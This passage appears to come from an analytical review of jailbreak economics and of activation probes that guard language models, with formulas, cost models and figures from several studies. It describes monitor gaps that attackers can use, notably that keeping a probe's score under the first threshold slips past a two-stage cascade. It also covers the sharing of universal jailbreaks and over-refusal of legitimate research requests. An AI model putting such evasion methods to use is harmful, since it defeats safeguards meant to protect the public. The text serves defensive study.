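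| Term | Meaning | Could an internal safeguard change it? |
|---|---|---|
| n | Uses before a fix | Yes, if it reveals the method sooner |
| v | Value of a full answer | No, this depends on the attacker's aims and other sources |
| t | Share of quality lost | Yes, if fooling the monitor also spoils the answer |
| F | Cost of finding the method | Yes, if a disguise that works is harder to find |
| k | People sharing the method | Yes, if a method that works on one model or account fails on others |
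| c | Cost per use | Yes, if the method often fails or needs adapting to each request |
| p | Chance of being caught | Yes, if its flags lead to a review of the account |
| L | Loss if caught | No, this depends on bans, identity checks and the law |

Under the term 1 − t, an answer of half the quality is worth half as much to an attacker. This understates the value of a phishing email, which can be mediocre and still work, and overstates the value of weapon instructions, where one wrong step may make the rest useless.

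The condition also covers only one model at a time. An attacker who can choose between models will pick the one with the largest difference between gain and cost, so they may leave a model long before attacking it becomes unprofitable. This matters because the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold between leading models, as Timm and colleagues found.

### Who drops out

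Suppose, purely for illustration, that the total value of a jailbreak to different attackers runs from $10 to $1,000,000 and is even on a logarithmic scale. There are then as many attackers with $10 to $100 at stake as with $100,000 to $1,000,000. Leaving aside every cost except the search, an attacker drops out if the jailbreak is worth less than F, and the share who drop out is

log₁₀(F / 10) / 5

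because the range covers five powers of ten. A search cost of $300 prices out about 30% of attackers. If a new safeguard raises the cost to $15,000, it prices out about 64%. By the standard set out above, this is clearly a changed outcome, since more than a third of all attackers have dropped out because of the new safeguard.

The safeguard removes the attackers who can't justify spending $15,000. They are most of the attackers, but they account for only about 1.5% of the total value at stake, because a single attacker with $1,000,000 at stake counts for as much as a thousand attackers with $1,000 each.

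If 50 attackers split the cost of finding one method, each pays $300 again, and the proportion who drop out returns to 30%. Splitting the cost doesn't reduce a loss of quality, because every attacker who uses the method gets the worse answers. If the jailbreak destroys 90% of an answer's value, the answer has to be worth ten times as much at full quality to justify the same expense.

| Illustrative case | Value needed to break even | Attackers who drop out | Their share of total value |
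|---|---|---|---|
| $300 search | $300 | 30% | 0.03% |
| $15,000 search | $15,000 | 64% | 1.5% |
| $15,000 search, half the quality lost | $30,000 | 70% | 3% |
| $15,000 search shared by 50 | $300 | 30% | 0.03% |
| $15,000 search shared by 50, 90% of quality lost | $3,000 | 50% | 0.3% |

These percentages depend heavily on the assumed distribution. If attackers' values were instead spread evenly in dollars, so that as many people had $900,000 to $910,000 at stake as had $10,000 to $20,000, a search cost of $15,000 would price out only about 1.5% of them. No one has measured the real distribution, but it probably has many more people at the low end, since the curious greatly outnumber spies and professional criminals.

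The value at stake for attackers also differs from the harm they do. A person who wants to kill strangers may have very little money. The novices in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues have less than $30,000, and some couldn't raise $15,000 however much they wanted the answer. The 64% who drop out could therefore account for much more than 1.5% of the harm. But if the jailbreak is on sale for $300, the safeguard will hardly affect them.

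### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

Dividing the entry condition by the number of uses shows why sharing and reuse matter so much:

v·(1 − t) > F/(n·k) + c + p·L/n

The search cost per use shrinks as more people use the method and use it more often, but c stays the same. If c is greater than v·(1 − t), the attack loses money at any volume.

Spammers face this risk because they pay for the disguise with every message. A hypothetical spammer who sends ten million messages and earns a hundredth of a cent from each takes in $1,000. If finding a disguise costs $300 once, the spammer makes a profit of $700. If the disguise costs two hundredths of a cent per message, the spammer loses at least $1,000, and sending more messages increases the loss.

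Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. Any cost that rises in proportion to the number of uses makes this impossible, which is why people have proposed a small charge for every email. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argues that criminals who have to put effort into each victim can make up for reaching fewer people only if a few victims are worth far more than the rest and the criminals can identify them.

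Most of the effort behind a universal jailbreak goes into finding it, and reusing it on another request takes little. A safeguard that multiplies F, the effort of discovery, by 50 may leave c, the effort per request, almost unchanged. Anyone who gets the method from a forum or a dealer also avoids most of F.

Published measurements don't always separate the two costs. *TRACE* (2026) calculates the cost per successful jailbreak by dividing the average effort per harmful request by the success rate. If an attack takes 20 attempts per request on average and succeeds on a quarter of the requests, each success takes 80 attempts. The paper then scores the defence by the ratio of this figure to the one for the undefended model. Cost per success is the right measure for an attacker who has to start afresh with every request, but it could greatly overstate the cost of the next answer for someone with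 a universal jailbreak.

A high one-off cost can still slow attackers down. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, analyse criminals who attack large numbers of computers at once. Building a new exploit, which is a tool that takes advantage of a software flaw, costs these attackers far more than maintaining an old one. The number of computers still open to the old exploit falls over time:

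N(t) = N·θ·e^(−λt)

Here N is the number of computers, θ is the share with the flaw and λ is the rate at which owners patch them. As long as enough computers remain vulnerable, attackers do better keeping the old exploit than paying for a new one. Allodi and colleagues checked the model's predictions against two million types of attack recorded by the security company Symantec. As predicted, mass attackers mostly exploited only one flaw per software version, preferred flaws that were easy to exploit and were slow to adopt new ones.

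So making new weaknesses harder to find doesn't necessarily drive attackers away. They may search less, use each discovery for longer and take more from a common pool, as the mass attackers do. The outcome then depends on how quickly the defender makes old discoveries useless. Here the provider of a hosted model has a great advantage over a software company, because it can update its model for all users at once. Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that it can take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable computers. The hypothetical developer in the safety case retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks.

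Fast fixes also make sharing less attractive. The example of 50 attackers who pay $300 each assumes that each gets full use of the method, but providers notice shared methods sooner. Suppose a jailbreak lasts for 400 uses in total, just enough for each of the 50 attackers to get the eight answers they need. If a better monitor exposes the jailbreak after 40 uses, only five attackers can get all eight. An internal safeguard that lowers n could therefore do more against a shared jailbreak than one that raises F.

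Patching does less to stop attackers who act quickly. Schechter and Smith distinguish thieves who rob one target after another from thieves who automate the attack and rob many at once, before any patch can arrive. A person who needs only eight answers from a model can also finish before a patch, by collecting them in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach is hard to apply when a few requests are enough to do serious harm.

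A defender can also try to turn the search cost into a cost per use. Herley's example is address space layout randomisation, which arranges each computer's memory differently, so that an attack designed for one machine fails on the next. If a provider's monitors differed enough between accounts, every buyer of a jailbreak would need a new search, and k would fall towards 1. A developer can also intervene directly in the market, as the developer in the safety case does by buying jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to a level that a novice might pay.

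### How the defender responds

The analysis so far assumes that the developer offers the same model before and after improving its safeguards. But better or cheaper protection may lead the developer to release a more capable model. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe releases a model only if its estimated risk is below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 units of expected harm per year. With a safeguard that prevents 90% of the harm, the developer can release a model that would cause 100 units without the safeguard, and with one that prevents 99%, it can release a model that would cause 1,000. If the developer releases the most harmful model the threshold allows, the expected harm is 10 units with either safeguard.

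F and v have both gone up in the entry condition. If the new model makes every answer 50 times as valuable, the attackers in the illustration have between $500 and $50 million at stake, and a search cost of $15,000 again prices out only 30% of them. Millions of honest users still get a more capable model, but not a safer one.

How far developers go in this direction has to be measured, and a threshold gives only an upper limit. A more capable model may also be harder to protect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents an economic model in which a developer divides its spending between performance and safety, and a parameter θ links the two. If θ is 0.5, a 1% increase in performance lowers safety by about 0.5% unless the developer spends more on safety. In that case, the developer can't expect its existing safeguards to protect the next model equally well.

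Requiring more safety at one point can also reduce safety overall. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a game between a regulator, a company that develops a general-purpose model and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In this game, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than no rules at all. Stronger rules that apply to both the company and the specialists can benefit them all, because the rules work as a commitment. The parallel with internal safeguards is loose, but in both cases a change that would improve safety if nobody else changed their behaviour can fail once others respond.

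A defender can also respond by blocking fewer harmless requests, as the email example shows. When a word costs 1 and neither side commits in advance, the provider applies the strict threshold 40% of the time and the sender adds words 25% of the time. If the price rises to 1.5, the provider needs to be strict only 10% of the time to make disguises unprofitable on average:

10 × (1 − 0.1) = 6 × 1.5

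Despite the higher cost of evasion, the sender still adds words 25% of the time, because that figure depends only on the provider's losses. The provider changes its behaviour instead, and now lets disguised messages through 90% of the time, up from 60%. More spam arrives, less honest mail goes to the junk folder, and the provider's average loss stays at 2.

The provider does better if it can commit to how often it applies the strict threshold. It then has to apply it only slightly more than 10% of the time to stop the disguises altogether, and its average loss falls from about 0.8 to about 0.2. Comparing safeguards at the same false-positive rate is the right way to find out what a safeguard can do, but it leaves out changes the provider makes to its threshold in response. In practice, users constantly press developers to block less, and developers may well use a better safeguard to do that.

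### Two games of jailbreaking

Recent papers have also modelled jailbreaking itself as a game. Their equilibria describe how often an attack succeeds but not who attacks, because the models assume that an attempt takes no resources and that the attacker can't opt out.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) treats a conversation as a game over several rounds. In each round, the defender leads by choosing how to respond, and the attacker sees the response and chooses the next prompt. Both sides know the whole conversation so far. If a jailbreak occurs, the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets −1. Otherwise, both get 0.

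In principle, one can solve such a game by starting with the last round and working backwards, which gives a Stackelberg equilibrium at every point in the conversation. The number of possible prompts makes this impossible in practice, so Han and Zhu use a local condition instead. A conversation that hasn't led to a jailbreak is in a local equilibrium if

v̄ ≤ ε

where v̄ is the average success rate of similar prompts that the attacker might have tried, and ε is a small tolerance. If the defender blocks a prompt but most of its close variants would have worked, Han and Zhu call the state "fragile safety".

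This distinction is useful, but the condition is weaker than a true equilibrium, in which even the attacker's best alternative brings no gain. Even with an average success rate of 2%, an attacker who makes 100 free, independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. The payoffs also include no loss from refusing harmless requests, so taken literally, they make it optimal for the defender to refuse everything.

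Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, study attackers who hide a harmful goal behind one or more techniques of disguise. The defender has a limited budget to divide among all pairs of goals and disguises, and one unit fully protects one pair. The attacker knows where the protection is weakest and gets the same payoff from every success. In the basic version, protection against one disguise doesn't help against any other. The attacker's success rate in equilibrium is then

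1 − (B/M)·p_max

where B is the defender's budget, M is the number of possible disguises and p_max is the probability of the most common goal. The defender spends the whole budget on that goal and spreads it evenly over the disguises, and the attacker uses all disguises equally often.

With 20 equally likely goals, 50 disguises and a defender's budget of 10, the attacker succeeds 99% of the time. If the attacker combines disguises in pairs, there are 1,225 possible pairs and the success rate rises to 99.96%. A larger budget hardly helps the defender, because the number of combinations grows much faster than any realistic budget.

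Wu and colleagues propose misleading the attacker instead. The model appears to comply but gives a harmless and useless answer, so the attacker settles on a disguise that the defender has chosen to guard against. The defender then has to guard against only one disguise per goal, and in the example the attacker's success rate falls to 50%. This works only if the attacker believes the answer is real. A novice asking about chemistry might, but a programmer can run the code and see that it doesn't work.

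A more realistic version of the game adds a form of jailbreak tax, in which answers become less useful as the attacker combines more disguises, until their value approaches zero. The attacker then has a best number of disguises, beyond which adding more loses more in usefulness than it gains in concealment. Wu and colleagues don't assume that quality falls quickly, since better models may make it easier to recover a useful answer from a heavily disguised exchange.

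The more realistic version also assumes that protection against one disguise partly carries over to others. Wu and colleagues regard complete carry-over as unrealistic and don't calculate its effect, but it follows from their general formula. If protecting a goal against one disguise protected it against all of them, a budget of 10 would fully protect 10 of the 20 goals, and attackers would succeed 50% of the time without any deception by the defender. A monitor that reads activations could come close to this if harmful requests look much the same inside the model however the attacker words them.

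## How safeguards inside a model work and what they cost to run

A training procedure can learn from examples what harmful requests look like inside a model, so nobody has to know the pattern beforehand. Cunningham and colleagues describe how Anthropic does this for Claude and give the formulas.

### From activations to a running score

The researchers start with exchanges between users and an assistant. Each has a label y, which is 1 if the exchange contains harmful content and 0 if it doesn't. For each token t, they join the model's activations from all layers into one long list, ψₜ, and compute a score:

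zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

W and b play the same role as in the simplest probe. σ again converts the score, here into the probability that the exchange is harmful given the text so far. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%.

A single token can score high by accident, for instance because it names a toxin in an essay on history. During training, the researchers therefore average the scores of the last M tokens:

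z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σ zₜ₋ₖ, for k from 0 to M − 1

They settled on 16 tokens, because detection got worse with much shorter or longer windows.

Training then adjusts W and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label. The weights wₜ add up to 1 over the exchange and are largest for the passages the probe scores as most suspicious. The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are. If τ is close to 0, only the most suspicious passage counts, and if it is very large, all passages count equally. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

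The unequal weights solve a problem that arises because the label describes the whole exchange, but the probe has to score the reply while the model generates it. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless question about fertiliser, and only one goes on to ask about explosives. With equal weights, the shared opening counts as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it a 50% probability of harm. With τ at 1, a later passage that scores 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of an opening passage that scores −4, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, which suits a live filter because a single flag stops the rest of the reply.

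Once the probe is in use, a running average replaces the window:

ẑₜ = γ·zₜ + (1 − γ)·ẑₜ₋₁

Here γ is the share that the newest token contributes. The software only has to store one number between tokens. The last step is to choose a threshold. In most of their tests, the researchers set it so that each detector would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

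### Why a probe is nearly free

The probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each activation. In the example that Cunningham and colleagues give, the model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe is also accurate for its size. Cunningham and colleagues tested one on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get help with weapons. It missed about 1.4% of the successful attacks, fewer than a text classifier built on a small internal model and slightly more than one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small commercial model. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

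Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the two text classifiers, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with theirs than theirs did with each other. This is the best evidence that a probe adds robustness as well as saving money. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody could adapt one to the probe.

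### The cascade that guards Claude

In the production system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe reads every exchange. If its score passes a first threshold, a classifier built on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

The system refuses if the result passes a second threshold. The probe can therefore flag 5.5% of real traffic, more than a hundred times the 0.05% flagged by the system as a whole.

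The classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score below the first threshold evades both. But that threshold is low enough that a harmful exchange must score in the same range as the lowest-scoring 94.5% of ordinary traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier ones that used only text classifiers. They counted an attack as a "high-risk" vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

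| System | Compute (first system = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

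The counts in the last column are too small to show that the probe reduced vulnerabilities, even though the observed rate is more than 40% lower than the text-only cascade's. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries with the probe. At the text-only cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. Finding one is compatible with any true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, a range that includes the observed rates of all four systems.

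The time it took to find the vulnerability isn't conclusive either. Red-teamers needed 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues point out is longer than the quickest success against each of the other systems. But the quickest of five or thirteen attempts will usually be faster than a single one. The two cascades also guarded different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak that got past either cascade on all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the text-only cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The lack of a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence about what the most capable attackers can do.

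The saving in compute is much more certain. The final system needs an eighth of the text-only cascade's compute, 3.5 units instead of 27.8. The first classifier accounted for about 77% of the text-only cascade's compute, and the probe that replaces it uses almost none. The second classifier used the other 6.4 units when it read 10% of traffic, and it uses 3.5 now that it reads about 5.5%.

The new system is less clearly successful at reducing refusals. According to Anthropic, its first published classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The new system's refusal rate of 0.05% is much lower, but the text-only cascade had already reached 0.036%. In the conference version of their abstract, Cunningham and colleagues call a system with the text-only cascade's figures "production-grade". Anthropic could apparently have guarded its models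 adequately without probes, but at a higher computing cost.

### Gemini and the problem of long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes for a different task, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input, at a single layer in the middle of the model. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of ordinary code, with the harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

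The simplest probe averages the scores of all tokens, which fails badly here. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 and 899,900 harmless ones score −1, the average is still about −1. An attention probe is more selective. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, which gives a list yⱼ for each token, and then takes a weighted average:

score = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

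Each "head" h uses learned coefficients qₕ to determine how much a token counts and vₕ to determine how harmful it looks. But hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens with small weights can together outweigh a few harmful ones.

Kramár and colleagues therefore designed MultiMax, which takes only the highest-scoring token for each head:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

If a single token can trigger the probe, the signal no longer gets diluted, but every additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one in ten million chance of triggering the probe, independently of the others, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens would trigger it about 9% of the time. As a compromise, the selected design computes the weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

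| Detector | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of token scores | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Attention in runs of ten tokens (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

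The weighted error in the last column covers nine tests, most of them on short prompts and conversations. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare, but it counts a false alarm on a legitimate security question less heavily than a missed attack. The selected probe was trained only on short examples. Training on long prompts also works, but it was 22 times as expensive.

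Kramár and colleagues also searched for better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. It tried about 2,500 designs and independently found one similar to MultiMax. Its best probe had a weighted error of 2.53%, not significantly different from the selected probe's.

Like Anthropic, DeepMind got the best results by combining a probe with a language model, but its cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and Gemini classifies the rest. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either detector alone. A cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

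The selected probe is a much weaker safeguard on its own. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. It also missed 8.6% of plainly worded short attacks. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are the harder test for any probe.

### How much the activations add

The model computes its activations from the text, so in one sense they contain nothing more than the text does. But even if a probe reading them does about as well as a language model reading the text, the activations might show how the model is handling a request, which an outside reader would have to guess.

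Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* with two questions about a model's behaviour. They asked whether the model had changed its moral judgement to agree with a user's hint, and whether it had accepted a code submission because of an instruction hidden in it. They trained some monitors on the model's original computation. Others had to answer the same questions from the same model's computation as it read a changed transcript. The researchers paraphrased the text, packed the whole conversation into one message, or added a note that this was a replay.

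Accuracy here means AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, the monitor with the original computation reached 0.96. The monitors with the repackaged and replayed conversations both reached 0.95, and the monitor with the paraphrase reached 0.88. Across all models and both tasks, access to the original computation raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. It helped more when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behavior.

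So most of the useful information comes from a capable model reading the text, and a second reading recovers nearly all of it. But a second reading by a large model takes a lot of compute, while using the activations from the first reading takes no extra compute. The study concerns misbehaviour by the model, not dangerous requests from users, but its results fit the figures from Anthropic and DeepMind. The clearest advantage of looking inside the model is that the defender can use a large model's understanding of the text while adding only as much compute as a very small model needs.

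### False alarms on legitimate work

A probe trained to recognise a dangerous subject will also flag requests from people who work on it legitimately. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) shows how severe this problem can be. Schwarz fitted simple probes to five open-weight models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from general collections. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on similar material, with AUROCs above 0.99.

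He then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request about the same subject. With their thresholds unchanged, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. More flexible probes blocked fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

The activations are probably not the reason the probes did worse on the matched pairs. Simple classifiers that counted words and letters also did worse on them, and when Schwarz trained probes on such pairs, the probes could distinguish the requests in all three models he tried. Developers with good training data should therefore do much better than his original probes did. But neither a probe nor a text filter can determine from a request whether the person has permission to test the system in question.

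Anthropic already trains its probes on plenty of harmless science, and false alarms persist. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, a study with several Anthropic co-authors, attribute this partly to the loss function. By concentrating on the most suspicious passages, it lets a few technical terms decide the verdict. They propose averaging the K windows with the highest scores, so that several have to agree:

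z_seq = (1/K) Σ z̄ₜ, over the K highest windows

The method uses eight windows of 16 tokens. Neighbouring windows overlap, so a harmful passage of about two dozen tokens can fill all eight. A further penalty discourages isolated spikes, but it applies only to harmless exchanges because real requests for help with weapons may be spread over several places.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new method caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong existing probes for streaming text. That improvement would raise a 60% detection rate to about 81%. A 1% false-positive rate is far too high for refusing requests but acceptable for the first stage of a cascade.

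Another response is to sort requests more finely. Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to use four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign.

### Larger models make better probes

Every new model needs a new probe because its activations are different. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) asked how good such a probe will be. They trained probes on 20 open models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. The six tasks included recognising false statements and harmful requests inside jailbreaks. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that determined the label, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the topic.

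They define a probe's error E as 1 − AUROC. With plenty of examples, it falls steadily as the model grows:

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in billions. For Qwen2.5 models recognising false statements, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling of the model's size reduced the error by about 14%. The error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. At this rate, halving the error requires a model about 23 times as large. In the other families, each doubling reduced the error by 7% to 24%.

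A second formula adds the number of labelled examples, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D·√N)

With no examples, the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. The error approaches the minimum E(N) as D grows, and does so faster for larger models because of the factor √N. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model needed about 8,200 examples to get halfway from 0.5 to its minimum error, while the largest needed only 240. Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to a family's smaller models and predicted the error of the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

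Defenders therefore get a better detector with each larger model and need fewer examples to train it. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, and a provider can use only the strictest. If harmful and harmless scores both followed bell curves of the same width, a probe with an error of 0.056 would catch only about 15% of harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Halving the error would raise this to about 28%. The probe can catch far more if it can send 5% of traffic to a second stage, so the scaling results favour cascades over probes that act alone. Wu and Wei also used fixed sets of examples, so their laws don't predict how well a probe works once attackers respond to it.

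### Safeguards trained into the weights

Developers can also use activations to guide changes to the model's weights. One early method, from 2024, is called circuit breakers. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), this method reroutes harmful activations while preserving harmless ones, and the model's harmful answers break down into disrupted text.

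The 2026 paper itself uses probes as the only guide for training. At each step the model writes answers, probes score the activations, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

L = (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β·L_KL

T is the number of tokens in the answers, hₜ is the list of activations at token t, and zₖ is the score from probe k. The first term is zero when every probe rates every token as clearly harmless. The second, L_KL, penalises changes in how the model responds to ordinary requests, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

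This training fails if the probes stay fixed. The probe loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers, averaging above 0.40 for harmfulness on StrongREJECT, a scale that grades how much real help an answer gives. Training had moved the activations across the probe's boundary without changing the behaviour. The sender in the email example does the same by adding just enough innocent words to get past a threshold.

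The researchers used a remedy similar to the spam filter's, updating the probes after every change to the model so that moving the activations was no longer enough to evade them. Harmful answers then became much less common in both models tested, while scores on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions stayed close to their original levels. One of these models was a copy of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse had already been removed.

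The models seldom learned to refuse openly, because the loss doesn't specify what a good answer is. At most 1% of the selected models' replies were explicit refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, the retrained Llama explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other replies, especially from the second model, Mistral 7B, were disrupted text. Such replies may be acceptable if the user is an attacker, but they would be unhelpful to someone whose legitimate request resembles a harmful one.

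This kind of safeguard costs nothing extra per request. It also withstood abliteration, a common way of stripping a downloaded model of its safeguards by removing the pattern in its activations that leads to refusals. Abliteration raised the standard Llama's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the retrained models' scores by between −0.03 and 0.07. That makes sense, because the retrained models hardly rely on refusals. The result doesn't show what would happen if someone retrained a copy on harmful examples, and the jailbreaks in the study weren't designed to defeat this defence.

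A provider can still combine this kind of training with a probe, at least in small models. New probes trained on the retrained models distinguished harmful from harmless text with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before retraining.

### What the defender can now afford

The most solid result is that a provider can screen every exchange on a small, fixed budget. On the probe cascade's budget, Anthropic could have run its text-only cascade on about an eighth of its traffic. If it had chosen those exchanges at random, someone making eight dangerous requests would have had about a one in three chance of avoiding screening entirely, whereas the probe cascade screens all eight.

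A provider may not screen everything, even when screening takes little compute. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. Cunningham and colleagues also found during development that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers are.

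A provider that already screened all its traffic with text classifiers could keep the savings, and attackers would notice little difference. It could also use them to make the first stage stricter. At the same cost as the text-only cascade, the new system could send about 44% of all traffic to the second classifier instead of 5.5%. To get past the probe, an attacker would then have to look more innocent than almost half of ordinary users. The refusal rate wouldn't have to rise, because the provider could adjust the second classifier's threshold to keep it fixed.

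In the email example, a cheaper form of strictness changes what the sender does. The strict threshold costs the provider 2, because honest messages go to the junk folder. Suppose that these messages get a second check instead, which delivers the honest ones, still stops the spam and costs only 0.1. If neither side commits in advance, the provider is indifferent between the two thresholds when

8 × (share of the time the sender adds words) = 0.1

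The sender now adds words 1.25% of the time, down from 25%, and the provider's average loss falls from 2 to 0.1. In this version of the game, raising the sender's penalty for each added word did not change how often the sender tried a disguise. Reducing the provider's loss from being strict nearly stops the attempts, provided that the second check catches the disguised spam.

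## Does evading an internal monitor spoil the answer?

A text filter and the model it guards process the same text separately, so an attacker can look for wording that the filter misclassifies but the model still interprets correctly. A probe partly closes this gap because it reads the activations the model uses to answer. Timm and colleagues recommend activation monitors for this reason, writing that in many cases these monitors can be harder to bypass than text filters because they are "coupled to the model's computation and understanding" of its own reply.

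Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model can give a useful harmful answer only if its activations represent the harmful content.
2. A monitor can read that representation.
3. Hiding the representation from the monitor damages the answer.
4. Evading the monitor therefore costs an attacker more than evading a text filter.

If all this holds, attackers face the trade-off that Dritsoula and colleagues modelled, in which they must accept a smaller reward to avoid detection. In the entry condition, t would be high for everyone who got past the monitor. A high t could matter more than a difficult search, because attackers can share the work of searching.

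### Content and harm

A model seems to need to work out what a question is about before it can answer well, however the attacker disguises it. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how three Claude models handled disguised science questions. The models' success at recovering the original question correlated strongly with their accuracy (coefficient 0.79).

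Disguising the text doesn't completely hide the harm from a probe either. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) compared several monitors on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Against one automated jailbreak, LlamaGuard, a widely used text classifier, had an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Another text classifier, Qwen3Guard, scored 0.79, and a probe scored 0.87.

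But "harmful content" in this argument can mean either the dangerous subject matter or the user's intent to do harm. To explain how to grow a pathogen, a model has to represent the microbiology, but it doesn't have to represent that the person asking wants to hurt someone. It uses the same microbiology to answer vaccine researchers. A monitor that flagged the microbiology would be very hard to evade, but it would also block those researchers, much as Schwarz's probes blocked most legitimate requests on dangerous subjects. A monitor with an acceptable false-positive rate has to rely on something more, such as signs of intent, and the model may be able to answer well without representing them.

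### What the probe picks up

Probes seem to pick up something that text classifiers miss. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe and two text classifiers, all trained on similar data. The two classifiers' errors overlapped more with each other than with the probe's.

Combining detectors that tend to miss different attacks is useful to a defender. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their errors are independent, compared with 10% when they miss the same attacks. In Anthropic's cascade, however, this doesn't help against an attacker who keeps the probe's score below the first threshold.

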